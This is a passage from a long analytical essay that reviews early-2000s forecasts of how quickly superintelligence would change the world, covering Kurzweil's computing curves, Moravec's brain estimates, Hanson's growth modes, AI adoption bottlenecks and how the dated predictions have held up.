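The number of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. At first only enthusiasts, rich buyers and specialists have it. Use then rises steeply and levels off once most people have it. In the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had a mobile phone, Swedes called it a *yuppie-nalle*, a "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes owned one and it no longer carried any status.

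Sandberg saw several reasons for knowledge to spread. People who sell information still have it afterwards, and scientists publish results that anyone can use. By the law of comparative advantage, even a group that is better at everything gains by specialising and trading with a less capable one. A group that teaches its trading partners also gets better partners. But people with advanced knowledge may trade it mainly with one another, which would leave the rest behind.

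Progress also requires a large group. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs more kinds of expert. A small team can't easily get ahead in every field at once without hiring so many experts that it stops being small. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. That estimate assumes human specialists. A superintelligence that could learn every field, or copy itself into a team, might need far fewer people.

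He also questioned the idea of a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else. To qualify, a technology would have to meet several conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, and people can't escape it by simple means such as hiding or infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent others from developing anything similar.
- The owner can detect such attempts.
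- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might retaliate irrationally.

The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected that the first developers of superintelligence or nanotechnology would also lack that control, because each technology would emerge from years of published research, early prototypes and competition.

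Sandberg's conclusion depends on the speed he was trying to estimate. If the leaders' technology doubles in power every D years and everyone else is L years behind, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a lag of five years, their technology is about 1.4 times as powerful if the doubling time is ten years, and 32 times as powerful if it is one year. His argument works well for a soft takeoff, but in a hard takeoff a rival only a few months behind might have no time to catch up.

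### Nanotechnology and slow experiments

More wrote that physical change would take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" appeared before the superintelligence. Bostrom believed that the order hardly mattered, because either superintelligence or nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to the other.

Bostrom used "nanotechnology" to mean mature molecular manufacturing, in which machines build objects from individual molecules. It would include a nearly general assembler, which could make almost anything from a design. If assemblers could also copy themselves and their total mass doubled every day, one gram would become a tonne in about 20 days, given enough energy and raw material. Sandberg's work on fast control gives another reason for interest in tiny machines, since their parts have less distance to move and can respond sooner.

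According to Bostrom, a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a human brain, on which people could run learning programs or uploaded minds. He guessed that suitable learning programs might follow within as little as a few years, but admitted the software could prove much harder.

He expected that without superintelligence, it would take several years after the arrival of nanotechnology before assemblers made most things, because designing complex machines would be an enormous job. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but it might still change important features of the world very quickly, particularly if these include thoughts and experiences.

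The fastest physical transformation needs both a superintelligence and an assembler, and the superintelligence would have to develop the assembler using ordinary laboratories. A commenter in an online discussion of *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* noticed this problem in Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, pointing out that the AI would have to invent nanotechnology without already having it.

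Loosemore and Goertzel had considered slow experiments at length in their reply to a list of possible bottlenecks that Sandberg had posted to the Extropian mailing list. They agreed that some processes can't be sped up by extra effort, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. But they argued that nobody can tell beforehand which experiments are like that. A researcher studying chip manufacture might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one might find a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner.

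As further evidence, they wrote that companies today complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, but "they do not complain that nature is just too slow". If laboratories hired twice as many scientists, they argued, some of the new ones would surely discover faster ways to experiment. It would be a strange coincidence if the world had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time.

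Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disputed this in his 2013 review *Singularity Hypotheses*. Companies have little reason to complain about how slowly nature works, since complaining doesn't speed it up. They may also hire researchers partly for status. And it need not be a coincidence that staffing and equipment speed both limit research at once, even if neither has reached a physical maximum. A sensible manager spends money on whichever bottleneck is cheaper to relieve, until another dollar does about as much good on staff as on faster equipment.

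McCluskey had the stronger argument. A shortage of scientists shows that more thinking would help, but not that a thousand times more thinking would produce results a thousand times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves wrote that an AI a thousand times beyond human level might produce a thousand years of science in one year, provided that the speed of experiments did not become a significant factor, which was the point in dispute. McCluskey accepted that experiments need not prevent a thousandfold increase over a century, but thought they were an important obstacle to one over days or weeks.

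Loosemore and Goertzel were more persuasive about money. They expected governments to consider an AI close to an intelligence explosion critically important and to fund it on the scale of the Apollo programme, whatever the state of the economy. They also expected finance, software and military organisations to adopt it early. So More was probably too quick to list money among the obstacles, at least for a machine whose abilities were obvious. But money would do less to speed up a slow experiment.

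### Forty years of business computers

More's main historical example was the computer. In his 2002 conversation with Kurzweil (More and Kurzweil), he said that businesses had used computers for decades before their effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when companies changed their organisation and working practices to suit the machines.

The dates support him. The British catering company J. Lyons ran a business program on its own computer in 1951, and General Electric bought a computer for office work in 1954. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In the United States, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade. So the gain took some forty years to show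 up clearly.

When US productivity growth did rise, the gain was worthwhile but hardly a transformation. Output per hour rises 16 per cent in a decade at 1.5 per cent a year and 33 per cent at 2.9 per cent, so the faster rate left the economy about 15 per cent more productive than it would otherwise have been. After about 2005, growth returned to roughly its earlier rate. This fits Hanson's distinction quite well, since the United States ended up with a higher level of output but no lasting increase in growth.

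The reason the gain took so long is less clear. More, who had seen the problem as a consultant, blamed organisations. Companies bought software to manage customer relations, and these projects often failed even though the software worked, because managers had planned badly and had not changed their procedures or what they rewarded employees for. For decades, computers were also too few and too weak to have much effect on national statistics. If computers earn 1 per cent of national income and their number grows by 20 per cent a year, they add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Some of the gain in the 1990s also came from making computers more cheaply, rather than from using them better.

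If computers had little effect because there were too few of them, rapidly adding capable machines would remove the delay for superintelligence. But if companies had to reorganise first, adding machines would not be enough. More's argument depends on this second explanation, which the computer case only partly supports.

In 2002 More added psychology and culture to the obstacles, calling them "future shock absorbers". He expected people eventually to understand emotions and social processes well enough to stop them from slowing progress, but probably not until close to the singularity. Kurzweil's equations might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stage, when practice caught up with technology. More put the possible delay at between a couple of years and twenty. His account thus allows a slow start followed by a very fast finish, which is closer to Vinge's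 view than More's talk of a smooth surge suggests.

### Are adoption times getting shorter?

Kurzweil replied that More's long delays belonged to the past. He measured the time from a technology's invention until a quarter of the American population used it, and argued that this interval was shrinking along with everything else. His widely reproduced figures are:

| Technology | Kurzweil's starting date | Years until a quarter of Americans used it |
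|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 |

The time new technologies take to spread is clearly shrinking, but by how much depends on the starting dates. The web spread quickly partly because many people already had computers and telephone lines. If we count from 1969, when the first computers joined the network that became the internet, it took almost thirty years instead of seven. Kurzweil also conceded that technologies not based on information were advancing more slowly. Max More agreed that delays were mostly shrinking, but mentioned fuel cells, which had existed for decades and were only then close to making a major contribution.

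Even on Kurzweil's figures, adoption times would not fall to weeks any time soon. From electricity to the web, the adoption time halved about every 43 years. At that pace, it would take more than three and a half centuries to fall from seven years to one week. In the last part of the table, from the personal computer to the web, it halved about every 13 years, which would bring it down to a week early in the twenty-second century. Neither extrapolation is a reliable forecast, but a transformation within weeks would require a much sharper break from the trend than any in the data.

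Generative AI continues Kurzweil's trend. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites a 2024 survey estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used it, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. But only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved its use, and the estimated rise in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first shows that the productivity estimate assumes a 25 per cent gain in each assisted hour. Use at work has probably grown since then, but Kurzweil's measure leaves out how much people use a technology, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who has reorganised a company around it.

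### Where AI gets held up now

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor developed a modern version of More's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a guide they published later that year. They describe a long chain of steps between a more capable AI and a changed society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what to do with them, and organisations and laws adapt. A review on Jotwell, an online law journal, uses the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion.

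Each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan compares the last step with the electrification of factories. Factory owners first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave machines separate motors and rearranged the building around the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

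Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI would not change their conclusion, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a rapid transformation directly from a rapid takeoff, but it is less directly relevant to a world where superintelligence already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is coherent or possible, depending on the definition, and say they don't know what would follow the period they describe.

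Some outside obstacles also disappear quickly when products improve. By their account, hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after they became available, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. An awkward menu had caused the delay, and one product release removed much of it. A very capable AI might also shorten the delays caused by bigger jobs, such as connecting old databases or training staff, but it would do less to speed up a regulator who had to wait for a vote.

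Not all the critics dispute the slow start. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as a central disagreement, though Narayanan and Kapoor think he has misunderstood where they disagree. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. She is right, because a superintelligence might plan the new factory layout and negotiate with the factory's owner, which electric motors could not do. We can learn from a gradual start how today's systems affect the world, but much less about a system that could carry out its own adoption.

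Software provides the best evidence on how much of today's gains from AI reach finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoided comparisons with people who might already be using AI privately. They measured output at successive stages, including commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for others to review changes) and releases (packaged versions for users).

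| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The tools range from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision. A seventeenfold increase in lines of code led to only a 30 per cent increase in releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because a program can write more than are needed, but commits also rose much more than releases, by 180 per cent.

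Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs carry equal weight and human effort stays fixed, output at a single stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount arriving from the previous stage and everything starts at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent. Making X ten times larger raises it by 26 per cent, and even an infinite supply adds almost nothing more. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how people checking and approving work can absorb nearly all of a very large gain.

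These measurements support More's point about slower organisations, but the point depends on people remaining at those later stages. Better AI might produce code that needs less checking, or do the checking itself, and the estimate of 0.25 would no longer apply. The study also does not measure quality directly or cover software that companies write for their own use.

One bottleneck lies outside programming. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores, and found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of the apps had almost no users. The data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to find them. If the apps were poor, a superintelligence could write better ones, but if people need time to find and try new software, even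 excellent apps would spread slowly.

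## What did the evidence of the early 2000s show?

Nobody in 2000 could observe a superintelligence, so people who disagreed about how fast one would change the world argued from historical data. Between about 1998 and 2005 they collected figures on the price of computing, the size of the world economy, the dates of great events and the number of inventions. Supporters of rapid change relied most on computing, which had grown steeply and was easy to plot. But computing is an input to AI research, and figures for it don't measure how capable the resulting systems are.

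### Forty-nine calculating machines

The best-known series comes from Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He took 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second each provided for $1,000, after adjusting for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. By his account, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula, in which C is calculations per second per $1,000:

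C = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or about one calculation a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The growth is doubly exponential, so the doubling time keeps falling, from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2050.

The formula is roughly right for its own time. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentioned an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). That is a little over 300 million instructions per second per $1,000, while the formula gives 1.4 billion calculations for 1999. Part of the gap arises because laptops cost more than desktops of the same speed, and an error of about five times is small on a curve that covers fourteen powers of ten.

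An independent series provides a better test of Kurzweil's formula. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computing per dollar had improved one to five trillion times since 1900. Kurzweil's formula gives about 250 trillion. The two are close for the years after 1940, when Nordhaus found average growth of 55 per cent a year and the formula gives 51 per cent. But Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the whole century before the Second World War, whereas the formula gives a 6,000-fold improvement in just the forty years to 1940.

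The early decades matter because they supply much of the upward curve. If computing hardly improved until about 1940 and then grew at a steady 55 per cent a year, a smooth line through the points would still bend upwards, but the bend would reflect one event, the arrival of electronic computers, and would be no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. The 55 per cent is an average, so it can't rule out some acceleration after 1940, but Nordhaus's figures make Kurzweil's double exponential look much less secure than his single one. They are also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's remark, in More and Kurzweil, that not even two world wars had dented the trend, because Nordhaus dated the great acceleration to around the Second World War.

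Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, suspected Kurzweil of "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curve he wanted. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that extra points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier imagined that some calculating device from 1901 could beat one from 2001. That comparison proves that computing improved, which nobody doubted, but the choice of machines could still affect how sharply the curve bends, especially in the early years, when there were few to choose from.

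### How much computing does a brain do?

To turn the curve into a forecast about intelligence, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He considered this a high estimate. It treats each connection as a simple calculator that is always running, but it would be too low if neurons also do complicated work internally.

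In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from what nerve tissue does rather than by counting its parts. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. This method is better in principle than counting parts, because it compares a piece of the brain with a program that does the same job. But it assumes that the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate, gram for gram, than the part that detects edges. The scaling is also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got a tenth as much.

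In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played chess about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check works only because he chose that efficiency. If Kasparov's efficiency was one in a thousand, the same result would imply a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

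Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, but that is under eight doublings and moves the date by only about seven years on Kurzweil's formula. The assumed growth rate matters more. The table starts from 2.5 billion calculations a second per $1,000 in 2000 and uses Kurzweil's figures for one brain and for ten billion brains.

| Growth in computing per dollar after 2000 | $1,000 buys one human brain | $1,000 buys all human brains |
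|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every 14.5 months, the formula's rate in 2000 | 2028 | 2068 |
| 55% a year, Nordhaus's average since 1940 | 2036 | 2089 |
| Doubling every two years | 2046 | 2112 |

The estimates in the first column are fairly robust. Anyone who accepted Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity and expected roughly the familiar kind of growth would have put hardware with that capacity in the first half of the century. Moravec, who used a lower estimate for the brain and a more cautious growth forecast, expected such hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. The estimates in the second column span more than sixty years.

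Kurzweil also wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed a kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, that is at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. He equated this saving with about six years of progress. However, the printed formula produces all his listed dates without the discount, so the assumption seems not to have affected them.

### From brain-sized computers to 2045

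Kurzweil did not think that enough hardware alone would produce intelligence. In his reply to Lanier, he expected sufficient hardware in 2020, slightly earlier than his formula implied, and the software around 2030. He expected machine intelligence to dominate biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050. He gave firmer dates in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

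AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traced the second date to an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil's book projects that $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10^26 in the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will add 10^35 calculations a second, a billion times the book's estimate of 10^26 for all living human brains together.

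This arithmetic does not explain why the singularity should require a billion times human capacity rather than a thousand or a trillion times. Growth from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years also means doubling every five months, much faster than Kurzweil's own 2001 formula predicts for that period. The appendix to Kurzweil (2005), *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives the double exponential again but does not measure what a given amount of computing can do.

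### Lanier on software

Lanier had pointed to this gap in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He argued that processors and memory were improving exponentially but programs were not. He considered programs unwieldy and brittle, and thought it essentially impossible to make a complex one both reliable and easy to change. He complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier. In his view, believers in imminent machine intelligence were counting on the software to appear by some unexplained miracle.

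Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He pointed out that complex software landed aircraft and monitored hospital patients with very few failures. His best example was speech recognition, on which he had worked himself:

| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Training by the user | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
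| Continuous speech | no | yes |

Unlike the earlier series, this one tracks something that machines could do, and it refutes the claim that software had stood still. But it has only two data points, both from a field that Kurzweil picked, and he called the improvement in accuracy dramatic without giving a figure. The newer program also ran on far faster computers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better programming.

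Kurzweil conceded that programming improved more slowly than hardware, estimating that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He based this on his own experience that three or four people could now do in a few months what had once taken a dozen people a year or more. At that rate, productivity would rise less than thirtyfold between 2001 and 2030, while hardware that doubled every year would improve about 500 million times. If people had to write an artificial mind the way they wrote other programs, his estimate gave little reason to expect one by 2030.

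Kurzweil expected them to copy the brain instead. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and a speech recogniser that used them could pick out one speaker from background noise. By early 2002 Kurzweil counted at least two dozen regions, out of several hundred, that researchers had satisfactorily reverse engineered. He called 2029 a conservative estimate for completing the rest. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, since the useful part of the human genome was only about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

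Watts's models were a real achievement, but two dozen regions are a poor basis for predicting a date. Researchers began with hearing because they can play a known sound and record the response. They have no equally convenient test for regions that handle planning or language, and counting regions treats them all as equally hard. The genome is short, but even a program of 23 million bytes can take a very long time to find. The neuroscientist David Linden later objected more generally that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain, which may well grow exponentially, with understanding it.

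Lanier also objected that for most important algorithms, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger. If each added item doubles the work, the faster computer can handle only about twenty more items. Kurzweil answered that the brain manages with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so human-level thinking can't require impossible amounts of computing. That is a good argument that machines could match people, but the fast transformation assumption requires them to go far beyond people, where Lanier's scaling problem still applies.

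### What AI could do

AI's record was mixed. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to critics, Bostrom acknowledged that classical AI, which relies on hand-written rules, had progressed less than its founders expected. He thought software would be harder than hardware, but he still gave a substantial probability to machines outsmarting people within fifty years, because researchers could imitate the brain, which works reliably despite its unreliable parts.

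Moravec explained the disappointment by the shortage of hardware. Through the 1970s and 1980s, robotics researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS. If a retina is worth 1,000 MIPS, their robots had a thousandth of the power they needed to see. In the 1990s their computers passed 10 and then 100 MIPS, and robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. This was the best argument of the period for using hardware trends to predict ability, because it explained past failures and predicted that performance would rise as computers improved. But Moravec had fitted it to a handful of successes after they happened. He also expected a long delay between adequate hardware, which he predicted for the 2020s, and robots that would start to rival human intelligence, which he predicted only by 2050.

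In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could complete a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. Computers had hardly become faster in those nineteen months, so most of the improvement came from engineering and software. The two races showed that a machine's ability could improve suddenly, and that trends in hardware speed would not have predicted when.

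### Moore's law and the next big curve

Much of the public confidence in exponential progress rested on Moore's law, which people quoted in several incompatible versions. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) compared these versions with the data. Gordon Moore originally wrote about the number of components on a chip at the lowest cost per component. Others extended the law to processor speed, then to the economics of computing, and finally to social development. The journalist Dylan Tweney, summarising Tuomi's result in *Does Moore’s Law still hold true?*, wrote that none of the variants matched the record well.

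Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the number doubled about every 25 months. If it had doubled every eighteen months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion.

Tuomi's criticism was more useful against the way people used Moore's law than against the claim that chips were improving quickly. Doubling every 25 months is still very fast, and he did not show that improvement had stopped. According to his abstract, writers had simply defined technical advance as development and smoothed out some of the irregularities in its history. With each extension of the law, people moved further from anything Moore had measured but still relied on his authority.

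Transhumanists knew about Tuomi's article. In October 2004, the month Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, a member of the successor to the Extropian mailing list asked about a slowdown in Moore's law. Weisgerber (2004) replied in *A slow down in Moore's law?* by reposting Tuomi's abstract, saying it was "time to remind people again".

Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving even when one technology slowed down. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But integrated circuits were already the fifth technology on his chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had followed an S-curve, and each time engineers had moved to a new technology as the old one approached its limit. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

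Four successful changes of technology are decent evidence that a fifth could happen, but they don't guarantee that it would arrive on time or that the next curve would be as steep. Kurzweil admitted that transport had levelled off at the top of its S-curve, and explained that communication had taken over many of its purposes. That may be true, but transport still shows that a technology can level off for decades without a successor.

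The data could not show whether growth would continue or level off. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, an S-curve of the kind described earlier grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. At 55 per cent growth a year, a ceiling ten times higher delays the levelling-off by only about five years. A reader could therefore fit either an S-curve or an exponential curve to the past data and get very different forecasts.

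Chislenko had suggested in 1998 why people keep finding exponential curves that seem to sum up history. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak, because it is the most exciting one at the moment, and forget that earlier trends excited them just as much. They first watched the growth of the human population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and each slowed down. By the time he wrote, they were watching computer memory and speed.

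This observation about which curves become famous doesn't show that any particular curve is about to flatten, but the curve for processor clock speed soon did. Computer advertisements had featured clock speed more prominently than any other number, and by 2005 it had nearly stopped rising, although chips were still gaining transistors.

### Three kinds of growth

Hanson looked for evidence in the economy. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady exponential growth:

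| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another growth mode appeared and sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Output had grown a few hundred times under each earlier mode before the next one took over, and it had already grown about as much under industry. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly" suggested a new mode within the following century.

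Unlike processor speed, world output measures an effect on the world, so this series bears directly on how fast a transformation could be. Hanson, a critic of Vinge, also did not need to assume superhuman intelligence. But two transitions are weak evidence for a pattern, and figures for prehistoric output are mostly guesses about how many people were alive. The 6.3 years is also the doubling time that industry would approach in the model, while the actual world economy was doubling about every fifteen years. With fifteen years, the same reasoning gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson's result made a very fast economy seem less absurd, but it did not show that one was likely or explain what would cause it.

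### Counting great events

Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Unlike computing, progress in general has no unit of measurement. He based the claim on the shrinking intervals between major changes, from the first cells through stone tools and the wheel to the World Wide Web.

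The physicist Theodore Modis examined such intervals in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He combined thirteen lists of the most important events since the Big Bang from various scientific sources. He assumed that the events were equally important, and that the sooner an event was followed by the next, the larger the jump in complexity it represented. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would decline.

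So the same sort of list that Kurzweil read as acceleration without end could equally support a slowdown. Neither reading deserves much confidence. Modis's curve also implied that we live about halfway through the life of the universe, and a list of events is weak evidence for such a claim. The basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail, so the lists may reflect how memory works at least as much as how history does. If a historian picks one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250, and so on, the gaps will shrink towards zero at the present day, whether the historian lives in 1700 or 2002.

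Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, reached an even gloomier result in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He counted about 7,200 important innovations and events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. By his count, American patents per person peaked in 1915.

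Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that the list of events was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. He had a point, but it also applies to the lists of milestones used to support his side. Drexler suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that some had grown exponentially and others had not. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation took place inside machines and systems, where a historian would not notice it. He may be right, but his claim would be difficult to check.

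Huebner's result depends largely on dividing the number of innovations by population. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so a rate of seven innovations per billion people a year means about four innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. The total is what changes the world, and it was more than ten times higher in 2005. His figures are better evidence that each innovation takes more people than before, which supports Hanson's argument that research problems get harder. Patents are weaker evidence still, because their number depends on the law, fees and how companies choose to protect their inventions.

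### What a careful reader could conclude in 2005

In 2005 there was good reason to expect computers to keep getting cheaper, and to expect hardware with the brain's computing power sometime between the late 2010s and the 2040s. The evidence for human-level software by 2030 was much weaker. It consisted of a few models of hearing, some progress in speech and driving, and Moravec's argument that ability follows hardware. None of the data series measured how much a more intelligent designer would speed up the next design. There was therefore practically no data to support either the claim that machines would go from human level to superintelligence within weeks or a confident denial of it.

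Even people who knew the arguments well could disagree widely about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's book, that it would take many more centuries or even millennia. He had worked on AI as a student and saw plenty of exciting progress, but he found no support in the history of science for the idea that a field must either be failing or reach its final goal within our lifetimes. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for dating AI, and that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far away. Powered flight, he wrote, had still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. He was right about that, but not knowing how to build AI was no reason to be confident that it was close, either.

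## How have the forecasts of that period held up?

Two of the main dated forecasts have come due, and both missed. Most of the others still have years to run.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 1965 | 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with about four years left |
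| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain | 2001 | 2023 | Missed, by 12 to 400 times |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open, but machines have passed short versions |
| Kurzweil: full reverse engineering of the brain | 2002 | 2029 | Open, but very unlikely |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2002 | 2045 | Open |
| More: the posthuman singularity | 2002 | 2020 to 2100 | Open |

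Good stated his forecast as a probability, so the miss could have been bad luck, but his earlier guess of 1978 was also wrong. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) recalled friends asking whether the world was on schedule. He answered that he still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and within the same window, which had six years left when he died in 2024.

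More's forecast has also survived, but he took less of a risk, because his window is 80 years long and Vinge's is 25. The longer window fits what he told Kurzweil, that he felt more confident predicting general trends than specific dates.

None of these forecasts came with a numerical probability, which makes them hard to grade even when they come due. Some forecasters now give probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, including video, logistics and mathematics. It gives AI systems about an 80 per cent chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of managing each harder one. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI systems should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, which readers can check within months.

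### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations a second per $1,000 at the start of 2023, and reaches 2 × 10^16, his estimate for one brain, late that year. A fair comparison is the RTX 4090, a graphics card that NVIDIA released in October 2022 at a launch price of $1,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*.

The card's speed depends on numerical precision, which is how many bits it uses for each number. The table shows NVIDIA's published peak speeds divided by the price.

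| Precision | Peak speed, trillions of calculations a second | Calculations a second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula's 2023 figure | Year when the formula reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 83 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210 times | 2015 |
| 16-bit | 330 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 52 times | 2017 |
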